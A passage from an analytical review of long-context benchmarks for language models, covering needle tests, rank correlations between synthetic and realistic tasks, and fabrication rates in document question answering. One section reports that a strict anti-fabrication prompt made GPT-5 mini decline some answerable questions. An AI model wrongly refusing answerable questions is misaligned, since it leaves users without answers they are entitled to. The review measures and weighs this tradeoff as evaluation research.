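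The second row is the cleanest comparison because only the question changes. The list is built the same way, and the right answer is still the planted run. To be sure that a run is the longest, a model has to rule out all the others, and Opus 4.6's score fell from 97% to 23%.

Length in tokens is also a poor guide to how much searching a task requires. When Jain and Velingker used shorter strings, 60,000 of them fitted into the same 128,000 tokens, and GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%. This comparison allowed 128,000 tokens of output. Under the usual limit of 16,000, most failures came from running out of tokens for reasoning, so the limit partly explains many of the low scores in the table.

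More output hardly helped with scattered decoys, and the size of that drop is puzzling. According to the published method, a decoy is a block of seven words. The first comes last in the alphabet, the last comes first, and the five between them are in order except for one swapped pair. Ten of the 5,040 possible orders of seven words fit this description, so a random list should already contain about

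26,000 × 10/5,040 ≈ 52

such blocks by chance. Opus 4.6 scored 97% in spite of them, so eight more should hardly matter.

The planted words may stand out because they are repeated. As written, the method appears to draw them from the same list it inserts them into, so they would be almost the only words that occur twice, and a model could use the repetition to find the target. Scattered decoys would make this clue unreliable, while decoys close to the target would strengthen it. In real documents, where words often recur, scattered decoys lowered Opus 4.6's score only from 61% to 49%. Jain and Velingker suggest instead that natural words are easier to tell apart than random strings. Repeating the experiment with planted words that occur nowhere else in the list would help decide between the two explanations.

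### Length without distraction

In all of these tasks, longer inputs are also harder to search. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove the search. They used short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and coding, and inserted filler between the facts at the start of the input and the question at the end. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

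They then replaced the essays with blank spaces, a less distracting filler. With 30,000 spaces, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still fell by 48 points. In one example, the model has to find *x*₃, given that *x*₁ = 100, *x*₂ = *x*₁ and *x*₃ = *x*₂ + 46. With 25,000 spaces in the middle, it writes that *x*₂ is 100, and then that it can't find *x*₃ because it doesn't have the value of *x*₂.

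Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The table shows percentage accuracy without filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no filler | Llama-3.1-8B, masked | Mistral-7B, no filler | Mistral-7B, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
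| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

With masking, the model can use the same words as in the short version, and only the distance between the facts and the question differs, which is encoded in the tokens' position numbers. To rule out distance as the sole cause, Du and colleagues also put the blank spaces first and the facts right before the question. Accuracy still fell, by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. But here the model could attend to the spaces, and a block of 30,000 spaces probably never appeared in its training data. Each test leaves one possible cause of the drop in accuracy, but together they are good evidence that finding the facts is not enough to answer correctly.

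The effect is much smaller in stronger models. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school arithmetic, 3.1 on coding and nothing on adding listed numbers, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the arithmetic. But Claude fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on general knowledge. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so Claude probably often failed to give a usable answer. Du and colleagues didn't measure recitation for these three models, which sometimes refused to recite, so "perfect retrieval" is established only for the two small models.

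The model recovered much of the lost accuracy when it copied out the relevant facts and then answered from the copy alone. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, Mistral's accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also rose from 70.6% to 76.2% with no filler, so copying helps somewhat even when length isn't a problem. The same method might help a judge model that finds the right passage in a book but reasons badly about it, although Du and colleagues didn't test it on checking claims.

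### Finding a cause and choosing a realistic setting

Researchers could not have obtained most of these results with natural documents, because other factors usually change along with length, as in HELMET's ranking task. With generated text, they can vary the distractors while keeping the length fixed, or compare models on the same test.

Yang and colleagues tested saved versions of Qwen2.5-7B from the training stage that extended its context window from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. Accuracy on the standard lookup task peaked after about 4,000 training steps. Accuracy on reasoning tasks improved only slightly and stayed near 10%, except on subtraction, which the model could already do. An average over many realistic tasks would probably have shown only that the model was improving.

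Generated facts also prevent a model from answering from memory, which is harder to rule out with real facts. Li and colleagues argue that HaystackCraft's falling scores show that models are using the text, but a model could still be answering some of the Wikipedia questions from memory at every context length.

These experiments can't establish which setting resembles real use. NoLiMa shows that shared words matter a lot, but it doesn't measure how often people's questions share words with the passage that answers them. A lawyer who has read a contract may ask about it in its own terms, while a tenant asking whether a dog is allowed may need a clause about "domestic animals". The ordinary needle test resembles the first case and NoLiMa the second. LongBioBench gives every person a hobby, so a question about one person's hobby can have more than a thousand distractors. A personnel database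 might contain that many similar facts, but few novels do.

HaystackCraft comes closest to a real setting because its distractors are what a search tool would return. But its difficulty depends on the search method, and real systems may search several times. In a smaller test with 100 questions, Li and colleagues made models rewrite the query and search again before answering. Scores generally fell with each extra round, as early mistakes affected later searches. GPT-5 mini matched GPT-5 with a single search but did far worse when it had to search again. The two models would have scored about the same on a test with one fixed haystack, even with realistic distractors.

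## Whether synthetic scores predict performance on realistic tasks

Controlled experiments can explain why a model fails a synthetic task, but they don't show whether a model that finds more needles will also write better summaries. To test this, researchers run many models on both synthetic and realistic tasks and compare the rankings.

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank *n* models on each test, and let *d* be the difference between a model's two ranks. Then

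ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

A ρ of 1 means that both tests rank the models in the same order, 0 means that the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other. The table gives scores at 128,000 tokens, with ranks in brackets, for six models that Yen and colleagues ran on several benchmarks. The HELMET averages differ from the paper's main results by up to 1.7 points, but the models rank in the same order.

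| Model | Plain needle test | RULER | HELMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 93.3 (1) | 63.8 (1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.3 | 65.3 (6) | 62.7 (2) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100.0 | 80.8 (4) | 54.1 (3) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100.0 | 86.6 (2) | 50.7 (4) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 75.8 (5) | 49.3 (5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 81.3 (3) | 47.0 (6) |

For RULER and HELMET, the squared rank differences add up to 30, so ρ = 1 − 180/210 = 0.14. Without Gemini 1.5 Pro, ρ would be 0.50, because one unusual model can change the correlation this much when there are only six. Gemini 1.5 Pro found the plain needle less than half the time but scored 91.0 on HELMET's harder retrieval tasks, so something other than weak retrieval, such as refusals or badly formatted answers, probably lowered its needle score.

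### Thirty-five models from HELMET

Yen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 35 instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests), most of them from 2024, on inputs of 128,000 tokens. No synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8 with the realistic tasks. RULER's overall score had a correlation below 0.85 with every realistic category. Tasks that hid needles among other needles correlated better with the realistic tasks than those that hid needles in essays, and questions with retrieved passages correlated best. Scores on one such set of questions, HotpotQA, rose almost linearly with scores on questions about novels.

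Yen and colleagues call simple synthetic tasks "poor predictors of real-world performance", which seems harsh for correlations near 0.8. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a ρ of 0.8 means that the two tests rank a pair of models in the same order about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the rankings differ mostly for models with similar scores, and a developer is likely to be choosing between such models.

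Later work has exaggerated HELMET's finding. *Uncertainty-gated selection for block-sparse attention* (2026) cites HELMET as documenting that RULER, BABILong and MRCR are "*not* predictive of downstream performance", but HELMET's synthetic tasks include neither BABILong nor MRCR.

The estimates are also uncertain. With 35 models, a ρ of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.63 to 0.90, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because many of the models are closely related. Comparisons between two synthetic tasks are more reliable than this interval suggests because the same models were evaluated on both.

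### Scores bunched at the top and bottom

On the plain needle test, most models scored either about 100% or about zero. Such a test can't put the tied models in order, and this limits its correlation with anything else. Suppose that a share *p* of the models pass and the rest fail, and that every model that passes is better at the realistic task than every model that fails. No pass-or-fail test could do better, but for a large group of models the correlation would still be only

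ρ = √(3*p*(1 − *p*))

The highest rank correlation that a pass/fail test can have with a full ranking of the models is 0.87 if half the models pass, 0.79 if 70% pass and 0.52 if 90% pass. A needle test that perfectly separated the stronger models from the weaker ones could therefore have a correlation of just under 0.8, the highest that Yen and colleagues found for theirs. The correlation they found may be weak because the test was easy for most models, not because of what it measures.

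Distracting needles spread the models' scores more evenly between 0 and 100%. Yen and colleagues think this is why the harder synthetic tasks better predict performance on realistic ones. The harder tasks may also resemble real work more closely, and the analysis doesn't separate the two explanations.

HELMET selects four synthetic tasks for its recall category, partly because they correlated well with the realistic tasks. It then shows that the four together correlate better with the realistic tasks than most single tasks do. The selection and the check seem to use largely the same models, so the result probably overstates the chosen set's correlation somewhat.

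### LongBioBench and its 12 models

LongBioBench, the benchmark of invented biographies, appears to do better. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.853 with HELMET at 128,000 tokens, based on 12 models. They don't say which kind of correlation they used. The standard way to get an interval is to convert the correlation *r* to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)) = 1.27

which has a standard error of about 1/√(12 − 3) = 0.33. The 95% interval for *z* is 0.61 to 1.92, and converting back gives 0.55 to 0.96 for the correlation. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate relationship as well as a nearly perfect one.

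Yang and colleagues report that LongBioBench correlates more strongly with HELMET (0.853) "than with other existing purely synthetic dataset RULER (0.559)". As worded, 0.559 is the correlation between LongBioBench and RULER, not between RULER and HELMET, so it doesn't show that LongBioBench predicts HELMET scores better than RULER does.

That doesn't show which of the two predicts HELMET better. If all three benchmarks cover the same 12 models, the correlation between RULER and HELMET has to lie within

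0.853 × 0.559 ± √((1 − 0.853²)(1 − 0.559²)) = 0.48 ± 0.43

or between about 0.04 and 0.91. RULER could be a much worse predictor than LongBioBench or a slightly better one. Even if 0.559 were RULER's correlation with HELMET, its interval with 12 models would run from −0.02 to 0.86 and overlap heavily with LongBioBench's.

Synthetic recall is one of the seven categories in HELMET's overall score. If Yang and colleagues used that score, part of the 0.853 comes from comparing one synthetic test with another.

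### Better models do better at everything

A synthetic score and a realistic score can correlate because both depend on general ability, even if the tests share no long-context skill. If the scores have correlations of *a* and *b* with general ability and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other is *ab*. When *a* and *b* are both 0.9, this is 0.81, which is close to LongBioBench's result. The models in both papers range from 1 billion to at least 72 billion parameters, so they must differ a lot in general ability.

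HELMET's published scores allow a rough check. Yen and colleagues report scores by category for 22 instruction-tuned models with claimed context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. The table shows how well three of those scores predict the models' ranking on summarisation at 128K. The last column covers only the 15 models that scored above 70 on synthetic recall, as the other seven scored about 50 or less.

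| Predictor of summarisation at 128K | ρ, all 22 models | ρ, 15 models with good recall |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic recall at 128K | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Questions with retrieved passages at 128K | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Ranking passages at 8K | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Ranking passages at 8K predicted summarisation performance at 128K better than synthetic recall at 128K did, even though ranking is a different task and the inputs were one-sixteenth as long. A correlation of 0.8 with a realistic long-context task is therefore weak evidence that a test measures long-context ability, since a test on much shorter inputs can reach the same correlation.

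General ability doesn't explain away the synthetic score, though. A partial correlation removes the part of a correlation that a third score can account for. With *S* for synthetic recall, *R* for summarisation and *G* for ranking passages at 8K, it is

(ρ(*S*,*R*) − ρ(*S*,*G*)ρ(*R*,*G*)) / √((1 − ρ(*S*,*G*)²)(1 − ρ(*R*,*G*)²))

Synthetic recall has a correlation of only 0.35 with passage ranking at 8K, so controlling for the 8K ranking score lowers recall's original correlation only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.57, which shows that recall contains information the short test lacks.

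Most of that information seems to come from the seven models that did badly on recall. Among the other 15, the correlation between recall and summary quality was only 0.08, although with so few models the interval runs from −0.45 to 0.57. A synthetic recall test looks useful for ruling out models that can't handle long inputs, but not for choosing among the rest. One reason is that a model can recite the relevant facts from a long input and still answer worse than on a short one, as Du and colleagues found.

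For two Qwen2.5 models, synthetic recall at 128K predicted which would do better with retrieved passages, but not which would do better on summarisation. With retrieved passages at 8K, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 72.5 and the 7-billion-parameter version built for million-token inputs scored 67.7. At 128K, the larger model fell to 43.0 and the smaller one to 59.0. The smaller model also scored higher on synthetic recall at 128K (86.0 to 38.4). A test at 8K would not have shown this reversal. On summarisation, the larger model stayed slightly ahead even at 128K.

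General ability also affects how Yen and colleagues validate HELMET. They have no human ranking of long-context models to compare it with, so they judge benchmarks by whether larger models beat smaller ones. They fault RULER for ranking Gemini 1.5 Flash above Gemini 1.5 Pro, and InfiniteBench for ranking the 8-billion-parameter Llama above the 70-billion-parameter one. It is reasonable to expect larger models to do better, and they cite evidence for this from Google's tests of three model families, but a benchmark that measured only general ability would also rank larger models higher.

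### Realistic tasks disagree with one another

The realistic tasks in HELMET rank models differently, so one synthetic test can't predict performance on all of them. Learning from examples and answering with citations correlate poorly with the other categories. Within the citation datasets, giving correct answers and citing the right passages are only loosely related. Among the 22 models above, learning from examples and summarisation have a slight negative correlation (−0.26). Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest on learning from examples (28.1) but fifth-highest on summarisation.

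Some of the disagreement has little to do with long texts. Yen and colleagues suggest that heavy instruction tuning may hurt learning from examples, and models often lose points for ignoring the required format. Still, the disagreement means that realistic tasks don't produce a single ranking of models for a synthetic test to match. For someone who wants to check summaries against books, the relevant figure is the correlation with that task, and an average over seven categories may be misleading.

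*LongBench Pro* (2026) uses only natural documents, in English and Chinese, and labels each task by how much of the text it requires. Researchers could use those labels to test whether synthetic recall scores predict performance better on tasks that need one passage than on tasks that need the whole document.

Realistic tasks are also an imperfect standard because models can answer some of the questions from memory. HELMET's retrieval questions come from public datasets about Wikipedia. Yen and colleagues kept only questions about obscure subjects for one of the four datasets, but the other three don't have this safeguard. At 128K tokens, Mistral-Nemo scored 14.6 on synthetic recall but 40.0 on these questions, and Ministral-8B scored 12.8 and 35.2. Ordinary prose may be easier to find than random codes, but the models probably also answered some questions from memory.

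Knowledge a model has memorized can help it on realistic tasks but not on tests built from invented facts, which lowers the correlation between the two. It can also raise the correlation between two realistic tasks that both reward knowledge, which may partly explain the advantage of retrieval questions as a predictor.

### One base model, three position encodings

General ability matters much less when the models compared are nearly the same. In *CoPE*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Llama-3-8B on the same data, with inputs of up to 64,000 tokens, changing only how the model encodes a token's position. The first version uses the standard method, RoPE, which rotates parts of each token's vector by an angle that depends on the token's position. Some parts rotate so slowly that they never complete a turn in the original training, and they behave unpredictably on longer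 texts. The second version cuts out some of these slow rotations abruptly, and the third, CoPE, fades them out gradually. The table compares the three at 64K, with a short test of general knowledge in the last row.

| Test | RoPE | Abrupt cut | CoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain needles (RULER) | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Needles among distractors (RULER) | 96.0 | 89.3 | 99.7 |
| Key-value lookup (InfiniteBench) | 24.2 | 11.2 | 31.4 |
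| Summarisation (HELMET) | 11.1 | 6.9 | 30.9 |
| Questions about documents (HELMET) | 7.7 | 10.3 | 15.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.2 | 62.4 | 62.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that synthetic tasks are poor proxies for real performance. The plain needle test is certainly a poor proxy here, because it can't separate a model that scores 30.9 on summarisation from one that scores 6.9. The harder synthetic tasks are better proxies in their results. Needles among distractors and key-value lookup both rank the three versions in the same order as summarisation does, although they understate CoPE's lead.

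Synthetic recall and summarisation scores diverge at greater lengths. CoPE's score on HELMET's synthetic recall fell from 97.9 at 64K to 34.0 at 256K, while its summarisation score rose from 30.9 to 32.4. A novel may mention its main events many times, so a model that misses most individual facts could still write a fair summary.

The size of the summarisation gap should be read cautiously because HELMET gives incoherent or repetitive summaries a score of zero. A version that often repeats itself will therefore score very low even if it can use the text. The RoPE version also looks like a weak baseline, since ProLong, another long-context model built on Llama-3-8B with RoPE, scored 26.0 on HELMET summarisation at 64K, more than twice the RoPE version's score.

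### Training on synthetic data

If training on a synthetic task makes a model better at a realistic one, the two tasks probably require a common skill. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025) fine-tuned two models on synthetic or real examples of three tasks, with inputs of 32,000 tokens. The synthetic examples ranged from natural paragraphs written by a language model to lists of random strings.

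In the first task, one paragraph contains the answer. The second requires three facts from different documents, and the third involves identifying which two of ten documents support a given point. The table gives F1 for the best of five kinds of synthetic data. The last column gives the improvement from synthetic data as a share of the improvement from real data.

| Task | Model | No fine-tuning | Best synthetic data | Real data | Share of the gain |
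|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Llama-3-8B | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 11% |
| One paragraph | Mistral-7B | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 37% |
| Three facts | Llama-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 83% |
| Three facts | Mistral-7B | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 118% |
| Two supporting documents | Llama-3-8B | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 95% |
| Two supporting documents | Mistral-7B | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 94% |

Llama's scores after fine-tuning on synthetic data and on real data differ by only 2 to 4 points on two of the tasks but by about 33 on the third, which is surprising because the third looks simplest. Llama could already do part of that task without fine-tuning, and the synthetic examples barely improved its score. From the real examples, it may have learned patterns specific to that dataset, such as how to phrase an answer, as well as how to find the relevant paragraph.

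These figures slightly favour synthetic data, because the best of the five kinds differed by task and could be identified only after testing. More realistic data wasn't reliably better. On the one-paragraph task, Llama scored 0.31 after fine-tuning on the most realistic synthetic data, well below its score without fine-tuning, and 0.48 after fine-tuning on random strings. Replacing real names with made-up codes helped a great deal, perhaps because it stopped the model from answering from memory during training.

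Zhao and colleagues also examined the models' retrieval heads, the components that copy relevant information out of the context. Training on synthetic data strengthened mostly the same heads as training on real data, but poor synthetic data strengthened fewer of them. The more closely the pattern of strengthened heads matched the one from real data, the better the model did on the real task. This is evidence of a shared mechanism, which a correlation between benchmark scores can't provide. But it covers only retrieval, and Zhao and colleagues found that having the right heads was necessary but not enough for good performance.

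### Tests that still separate the leading models

The plain needle test stopped separating the best models in 2024. In *HELM Long Context*, Mai and Attia (2025) chose five tasks for a public leaderboard in September 2025. They looked for tasks with inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens and noted that recent models had not yet saturated many of them. They took two question-answering tests from RULER, and a multiple-choice test and a novel-summarization test from InfiniteBench. The fifth was OpenAI's MRCR, in which a model has to pick out one of several nearly identical requests from a long conversation.

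By late 2026, at least one prominent ranking included none of the usual long-context benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the nine tests in the company's Intelligence Index, which do not include RULER, HELMET or MRCR. Skill with long inputs probably still raises a model's score. Claude Fable 5.2, which led the index in November 2026, processed 28.3 billion input tokens during the tests and generated 275 million output tokens, a ratio of about 100 to 1. Much of that input is likely to be an agent rereading its own growing history. But the overall score also reflects coding, science and much else, so it can't show which model handles long texts best.

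Among recent dedicated tests, Jain and Velingker's word-list tasks show the largest gap between models. Opus 4.6 scored far higher than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the basic version, and the harder versions still leave plenty of room for improvement. These results are from July 2026 and predate Claude Fable 5.2. The three models might rank differently on summaries of real documents, since the word-list tasks involve finding words in alphabetical order.

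## Measuring how often models add unsupported content

Someone choosing a model to answer questions about leases wants to know how often its answers include claims the leases don't support. Some researchers measure this by generating the documents from known facts, so a program can score the answers against an answer key. Others let the model write freely and count how many of its outputs a detector flags.

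### Questions about things that aren't there

Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, describes a method called RIKER that starts from a database:

1. A program fills the database with invented people, companies and properties, and with facts that connect them.
2. Templates turn the facts into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The same sales agent may appear in all three, and no language model writes any of the text.
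3. The program draws questions from the database, along with their answers.

Some of the questions have no answer in the documents. One kind asks about a person or company that the documents never mention, and the right answer is "Unknown". The program takes these names from the unused names in the pool that supplied the real ones, so they look just as plausible. The other kind asks for a detail that a particular document leaves out, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause, and the right answer is "N/A". The fabrication rate is the share of these unanswerable questions that a model gets wrong.

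A specific answer about a person who doesn't exist can't have come from the documents. When a model gives the wrong pet deposit, it may have taken the figure from another lease. That would be more a misreading than an invention, but the lease in question still doesn't support the figure.

### Fabrication rates from 32K to 200K tokens

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, applied the method to 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ranging from 1 billion to 480 billion parameters. The study tested all 35 at a context length of 32K tokens, 26 at 128K and 11 at 200K. It ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is) and used 172 billion tokens in total.

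The table shows fabrication rates in per cent for some of the models, each at its best temperature. The last row is the median of the 11 models that ran at every length, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 | – |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4 | 7.4 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.5 | 30.6 | – |
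| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 78.3 | 85.8 | – |
| Median of the same 11 models | 23.3 | 22.1 | 41.0 |

Roig emphasises that the lowest rate rises from 1.2% to 3.2% and then to more than 10%. The last increase is partly due to a change of models, because the five models with the lowest rates at 32K weren't run at 200K. When each model is compared with itself, the rate rose between 32K and 128K for 19 of the 26 models and fell for seven. Between 32K and 200K it rose for all 11 models, though by less than a percentage point for one of them.

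In the original RIKER study, the number of documents grew along with length, from 110 in the 32K collection to 637 in the 200K collection, so a made-up name had many more real names to be confused with.

The exact rates should be treated with some caution. The percentages at 32K are consistent with a set of 126 absent-fact questions, each asked eight times, so GLM 4.5's 1.2% would be 12 fabricated answers out of 1,008, which could all come from two questions. The original study had only about 11 such questions at 32K, and Qwen3 Next fabricated answers to 41% of them. On a larger set of 600 in the same study, its rate was 20%, still far above the 7% to 8% it scored in 2026 at the two shorter lengths. GLM 4.5 did best in both studies, so the method seems good at identifying the extremes, but a rate of 7% shouldn't be read as a fixed property of a model.

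How well a model finds facts in a text is a poor predictor of how often it invents them. With 32K tokens of context, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 91% and 90% of questions about facts in a single document. When asked about facts that were not in the document, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated 3% of its answers and Llama 3.1 70B fabricated 50%. The two models would score about equally on a benchmark that only covers facts in the text, as most needle tests do.

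The advice on temperature is less convincing. Roig reports that a temperature above zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, and argues that setting it to zero can increase hallucination for most models. But Roig tested three settings above zero, so if temperature made no difference, one of them would have the lowest rate about 75% of the time. They did in only 53% of combinations. A better reason to avoid zero than these counts is that some models get stuck repeating themselves at that setting. At a context length of 128K, Llama 3.1 8B did so in 14% of its responses with the temperature at zero and 2% with it at one.

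### Telling a model not to make things up

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to invent answers. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested the benefits and drawbacks of this instruction in *Not All Needles Are Found*. They put a paragraph of invented facts into a condensed version of Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine* and asked four models 30 questions about it. Some questions were about stated facts, some required simple inferences, and some were about things the text never mentions. They tested ten text lengths, up to each model's limit, and ten positions for the paragraph.

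Both prompts tell the model to infer the most logical answer if the story doesn't state one. The strict prompt adds that if the story doesn't imply an answer either, the model should reply that it is not mentioned, and includes the instruction "Don't make it up." The ordinary prompt doesn't give the model the option of declining, so it probably encourages some guessing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the ordinary prompt and then with the strict one, counting declining as correct when the fact is absent.

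| Model | Stated facts | Inferences | Absent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4 → 98.0 | 98.5 → 98.9 | 86.5 → 87.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 92.1 | 74.1 → 89.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7 → 78.8 | 58.5 → 58.0 | 83.2 → 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.4 → 98.7 | 93.6 → 94.0 | 86.7 → 91.2 |
| GPT-5 mini, longest texts only | 89.0 → 72.0 | 88.0 → 68.0 | 73.0 → 90.0 |

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call the loss of correct answers a "Safety Tax" and attribute it to models declining to answer when the fact is present. In these results, only GPT-5 mini lost many correct answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved on absent facts while losing almost no correct answers, and the instruction hardly changed the results for the other two models.

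Whether the strict prompt is worth using with GPT-5 mini depends on how often people ask about facts that aren't in the text. Averaged over all lengths, the prompt prevents about 16 fabrications per 100 questions about absent facts and loses about 5 correct answers per 100 other questions. If a fabricated answer and a lost correct answer are equally bad, the prompt does more good than harm when more than about 24% of questions concern absent facts. On the longest texts, the threshold is 52%. Both thresholds are lower if a fabrication does more harm than a refusal, as it would in a legal or medical setting.

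GPT-5 mini also graded every quiz, including its own. Self-preference is less of a concern here than in open-ended judging, because the grader had an answer key and its grades matched a human's on 59 of 60 answers.

In a second experiment, the researchers scattered ten sentences of facts through texts of the maximum length, in nine different patterns, instead of keeping the facts together in one paragraph. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on stated facts fell from 68% when the facts were together to an average of 34% across the patterns. Accuracy fell from 89% to 72% for GPT-5 mini and from 99% to 81% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by only about one percentage point for DeepSeek-V3.2.

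The results for single patterns are much weaker evidence. GPT-5 mini got all ten stated facts right in one pattern and none in another, and a significance test puts the probability of a difference this large arising by chance at about 1 in 100,000. But that test treats the ten answers in each pattern as independent, when they came from a single response to a single prompt. The model may well have produced all ten zeros by declining every question in one response, because that response also got every inference wrong and every absent-fact question right.

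### Scoring answers and refusals together

A model that declines every question never fabricates, so a fabrication rate means little without a measure of wrongful refusals. LongBioBench, the benchmark of invented biographies, combines the two in one score. Yang and colleagues ask each question twice, once with the relevant sentence in the text and once with it removed. The model passes only if it answers correctly the first time and declines the second, so a model that always or never declines scores zero. The second version is a reasonable test of whether a model will guess, because the text still gives the same kind of fact about hundreds of other people.

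This scoring is strict. If a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly when the fact is present and declines a share *r* when it is absent, its score must lie between

*a* + *r* − 1 and min(*a*, *r*)

A model that gets each part right 95% of the time could therefore score as low as 90%. No model averaged more than 90% on this task and a citation task combined, but that result is not as bad as it sounds.

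In the citation task, each biography has a number, and the model is scored only on whether it gives the number of the biography that contains its answer. GPT-4o ranked first on lookup and reasoning but lower on citing and declining to answer, which fits the RIKER finding that fact-finding and restraint are different skills.

Yang and colleagues tested checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B from context-extension training. As the training went on, the checkpoints got steadily worse at citing sources and declining to answer, even though lookup had improved. They hadn't yet gone through instruction tuning, so the finished model may not have the same problem. The result is still a reason to retest refusals after extending a model's context window.

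### Scoring summaries with a detector

Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, measures hallucination in summaries. Its public leaderboard uses more than 7,700 articles of up to 32K tokens on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sport. Vectara keeps the articles private so that developers can't train on them. It prompts each model to use only the information in the article, infer nothing, and keep the summary under 20% of the article's length.

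Vectara's own detector, HHEM, gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. If a model replies that it is unable to summarise the text, that reply doesn't count towards its hallucination rate. The leaderboard reports a separate answer rate, so readers can see whether a model with a low hallucination rate often refused.

When this version of the leaderboard launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Several models known for stronger reasoning did worse. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. The pattern seems to have lasted. In a May 2026 snapshot that CodingFleet reproduces, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate is 10.4% and Claude Opus 4.7's is 12.0%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's is 9.8%.

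Hallucination rates also rise with the length of the article. Some of that increase would happen even if the error rate per sentence stayed constant, because longer articles allow longer summaries, and a summary counts as containing a hallucination if even one sentence is unsupported. If 1% of sentences are unsupported and the errors are independent, about 5% of five-sentence summaries and 33% of forty-sentence summaries contain a hallucination.

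Vectara's announcement doesn't show how often HHEM is right, because it gives no error rate and no comparison with human labels. In an earlier announcement, *HHEM 2.1*, Vectara says that version detects hallucinations better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but both are old models, and the leaderboard now uses HHEM-2.3, according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's researchers Tamber, Bao and colleagues cite the limitations of current detectors as the reason for developing a second method, a judge model that works from examples labelled by people.

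### Why rare hallucinations are hard to count

Suppose that a detector is right 83% of the time on hallucinated outputs and 83% of the time on clean ones. That is about as good as the prompted judge on RAGTruth. Now use it on 2,000 outputs, of which 5% are hallucinated:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated (100) | 83 | 17 |
| Clean (1,900) | 323 | 1,577 |

The detector flags 406 outputs, or 20%, when the true rate is 5%. Four in five of these flags are false alarms because clean outputs far outnumber those with unsupported content.

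The same errors make differences between models look smaller than they are. With this detector, a model that never hallucinated would have a flagged rate of 17%, compared with 18.3% for a model that hallucinates in 2% of its outputs and 22.3% for one that hallucinates in 8%.

If the detector's error rates are known, it is possible to work backwards. Let *p* be the true rate and *f* the flagged rate. Sensitivity is another name for recall. The flagged outputs are the real catches plus the false alarms:

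*f* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*)(1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.203 + 0.83 − 1)/(0.83 + 0.83 − 1) = 0.033/0.66 = 0.05, as it should be.

By the same formula, a detector's flagged rate can't be lower than its false-alarm rate, as long as it flags hallucinated outputs at least as often as clean ones. HHEM flags 3.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's summaries, so it wrongly flags at most 3.3% of that model's clean summaries, which is much better than the detector in the example. The flagged rate doesn't measure how many hallucinations HHEM misses. The true hallucination rate would be 6.6% if HHEM caught only half of them and raised no false alarms, and it could be zero if every flag were a false alarm.

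### When the correction fails

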